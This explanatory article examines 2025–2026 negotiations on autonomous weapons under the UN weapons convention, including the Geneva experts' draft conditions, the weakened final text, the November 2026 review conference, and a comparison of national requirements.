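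For weapons that attack objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their use, location or purpose, and can stop being lawful targets when these change. For example, a civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may carry children in the afternoon, and a weapon that can recognise the bus but not who is on it would attack it both times.

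The launcher-hunting drone would pass this test because a rocket launcher is always a military target. But the drone could still mistake a truck for a launcher, or harm a crew that had climbed out to surrender beside their launcher. The restriction prevents one kind of mistake, and testing and operating limits have to address the others.

### The Geneva conditions, one by one

The experts kept revising their conditions during 2026. By July their draft also required weapons to work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, according to the ICRC. Of the conditions in the December 2025 draft, some concern the robot itself, some concern how an army uses it, and others concern the people in charge:

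| Condition in the draft | What it concerns | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or can't be used lawfully | The robot | It must be able to tell launchers from other vehicles |
| No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Its use | The army may send it over an empty valley but not a crowded town |
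| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Its use | Nobody may set buses as its targets |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, except a few for training and countermeasures | The people in charge | A government may not sell a version that fails the first condition |
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal duties | The people in charge | A named officer approves the launch |
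| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Its use | Launchers only, for two hours, in one valley |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention, including through learning | The robot | It can't add fuel lorries to its list |
| Timely deactivation, self-deactivation or self-destruction | The robot | It disables itself after two hours |
| A defined perimeter and military objects only | Its use | It stops following a launcher that leaves the valley |
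| Legal reviews, repeated after significant modifications | The people in charge | New recognition software goes back to the lawyers |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | The robot | Testers include decoys, smoke and civilian trucks |
| Measures against bias in the data | The robot | Engineers check how it treats vehicles missing from its training pictures |
| Measures against automation bias | The people in charge | Officers practise rejecting its mistakes |
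| Understandable controls, instructions and training | The robot and the people in charge | The officer knows when the drone shouldn't fly |
| Human responsibility, and investigation of possible violations | The people in charge | Somebody examines the wreck and the log if it hits a bus |

Five of the draft's fifteen conditions concern only the people in charge and four concern only how the machine is used, so a perfect machine would not satisfy the draft by itself. Whether a drone is lawful can depend on where it is used.

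None of the conditions requires anybody to watch the weapon continuously. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and people can exercise much of that beforehand by setting limits. A drone that disables itself after two hours can meet the condition on deactivation even if nobody can call it back. Türkiye said on the record in September that it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase.

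The limit on the number of attacks matters most when an army launches many weapons at once. If 5 per cent of drones hit a civilian truck, launching 200 causes ten wrongful attacks on average. A commander seldom knows the true error rate, but if the army allows only 20 attacks, no more than 20 can be wrongful, whatever the rate. The draft doesn't suggest a number for this or any other limit.

### What the final text lost

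States adopted the experts' final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those that insisted on weakening it. Four changes matter for deciding when a weapon may work alone:

- The final version no longer mentions design and development.
- It doesn't refer to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In August the ICRC had called the July draft's requirements on these essential.
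- It covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law, and so leaves out the human rights rules that govern policing.
- It drops the reference to ethical considerations.

In den Bosch says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That covers part of what predictability meant. But a buyer could more easily justify rejecting an unreliable drone by pointing to the word "reliable".

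In den Bosch removed the paragraph that set a condition on making and transferring weapons because delegates couldn't agree on whether to use "shall" or "should". He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision but accepted it.

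The agreement reached at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons isn't binding. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to international law.

### The review conference of November 2026

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

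The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November and extended the experts' talks by two years. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

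The new mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. The experts will consider how existing humanitarian law applies, what measures would put it into practice, and whether states need to write down or develop the law further. They will also recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

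Support for going further had grown fast. Varella counted 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025. A year later there were 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its 128 votes. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, but a state can support an instrument without wanting it to be binding. By November around 100 countries supported binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop it from acting on this support.

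In September, China's delegation asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain, which had previously considered existing law sufficient, joined the November consensus. Türkiye has said the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control them. The first point is correct, so a treaty that repeated existing law would add little, and the case for a treaty depends mostly on rules that go beyond that law. The two clearest candidates are the ICRC's proposals to ban targeting people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The experts' draft contained neither when the ICRC commented on it in August.

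Russia's third point is weaker because, if every state chooses its own form of control, the word "control" can cover both an officer who approves each shot and one who approved the weapon's use across a valley a week earlier. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

The delay also puts civilians at risk. War on the Rocks describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Outsiders often can't check such reports because public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in an attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Better records would make these reports easier to check, whether or not states agree on a treaty.

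States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a mine ban did in the 1990s after consensus talks failed to produce one. They agreed on a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could ban more than a consensus text would, but several of the countries most likely to build the weapons might not join.

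### How the requirements compare

None of the requirements below makes approval depend on an autonomous weapon outperforming a simpler one. The Chinese row applies only to weapons with all five features, and the Dutch row combines the government's position with the Hague Centre's advice.

| Body | Goals | Awareness | Effectiveness | Ethics | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In 2011, an autonomous system had to understand intent; current policy sets no such test | In 2011, as good as a person's; current policy sets no level | Every weapon goes through safety and legal checks | People stay responsible and accountable | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
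| China | A weapon may not learn its way beyond what people expected | It may not attack regardless of conditions and targets | No test | Other autonomous weapons are acceptable under human control | People must be able to stop it |
| Netherlands | Commanders add rules for each mission | Users can understand and predict its decisions | Realistic tests | Humanitarian law built into the design; shared accountability | Meaningful human control, which people may exercise before launch |
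| Red Cross | Only objects that are military by nature | Users can anticipate and limit its effects | Predictable and reliable targeting, tested in varied conditions | No weapons that target people | Human judgement and control, with specific measures |
| Geneva experts, 2025 draft | The weapon can't significantly change its mission by itself | People understand its abilities, limits and effects | Testing, including realistic simulations | Humanitarian law; the 2026 text dropped the reference to ethics | Human judgement and control, with no duty to watch constantly |
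| United States | Attacks stay within the intended time, area and other limits | Monitoring detects changes in surroundings and use | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | The law of war and the Pentagon's AI principles | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment, with senior review unless the weapon is exempt |
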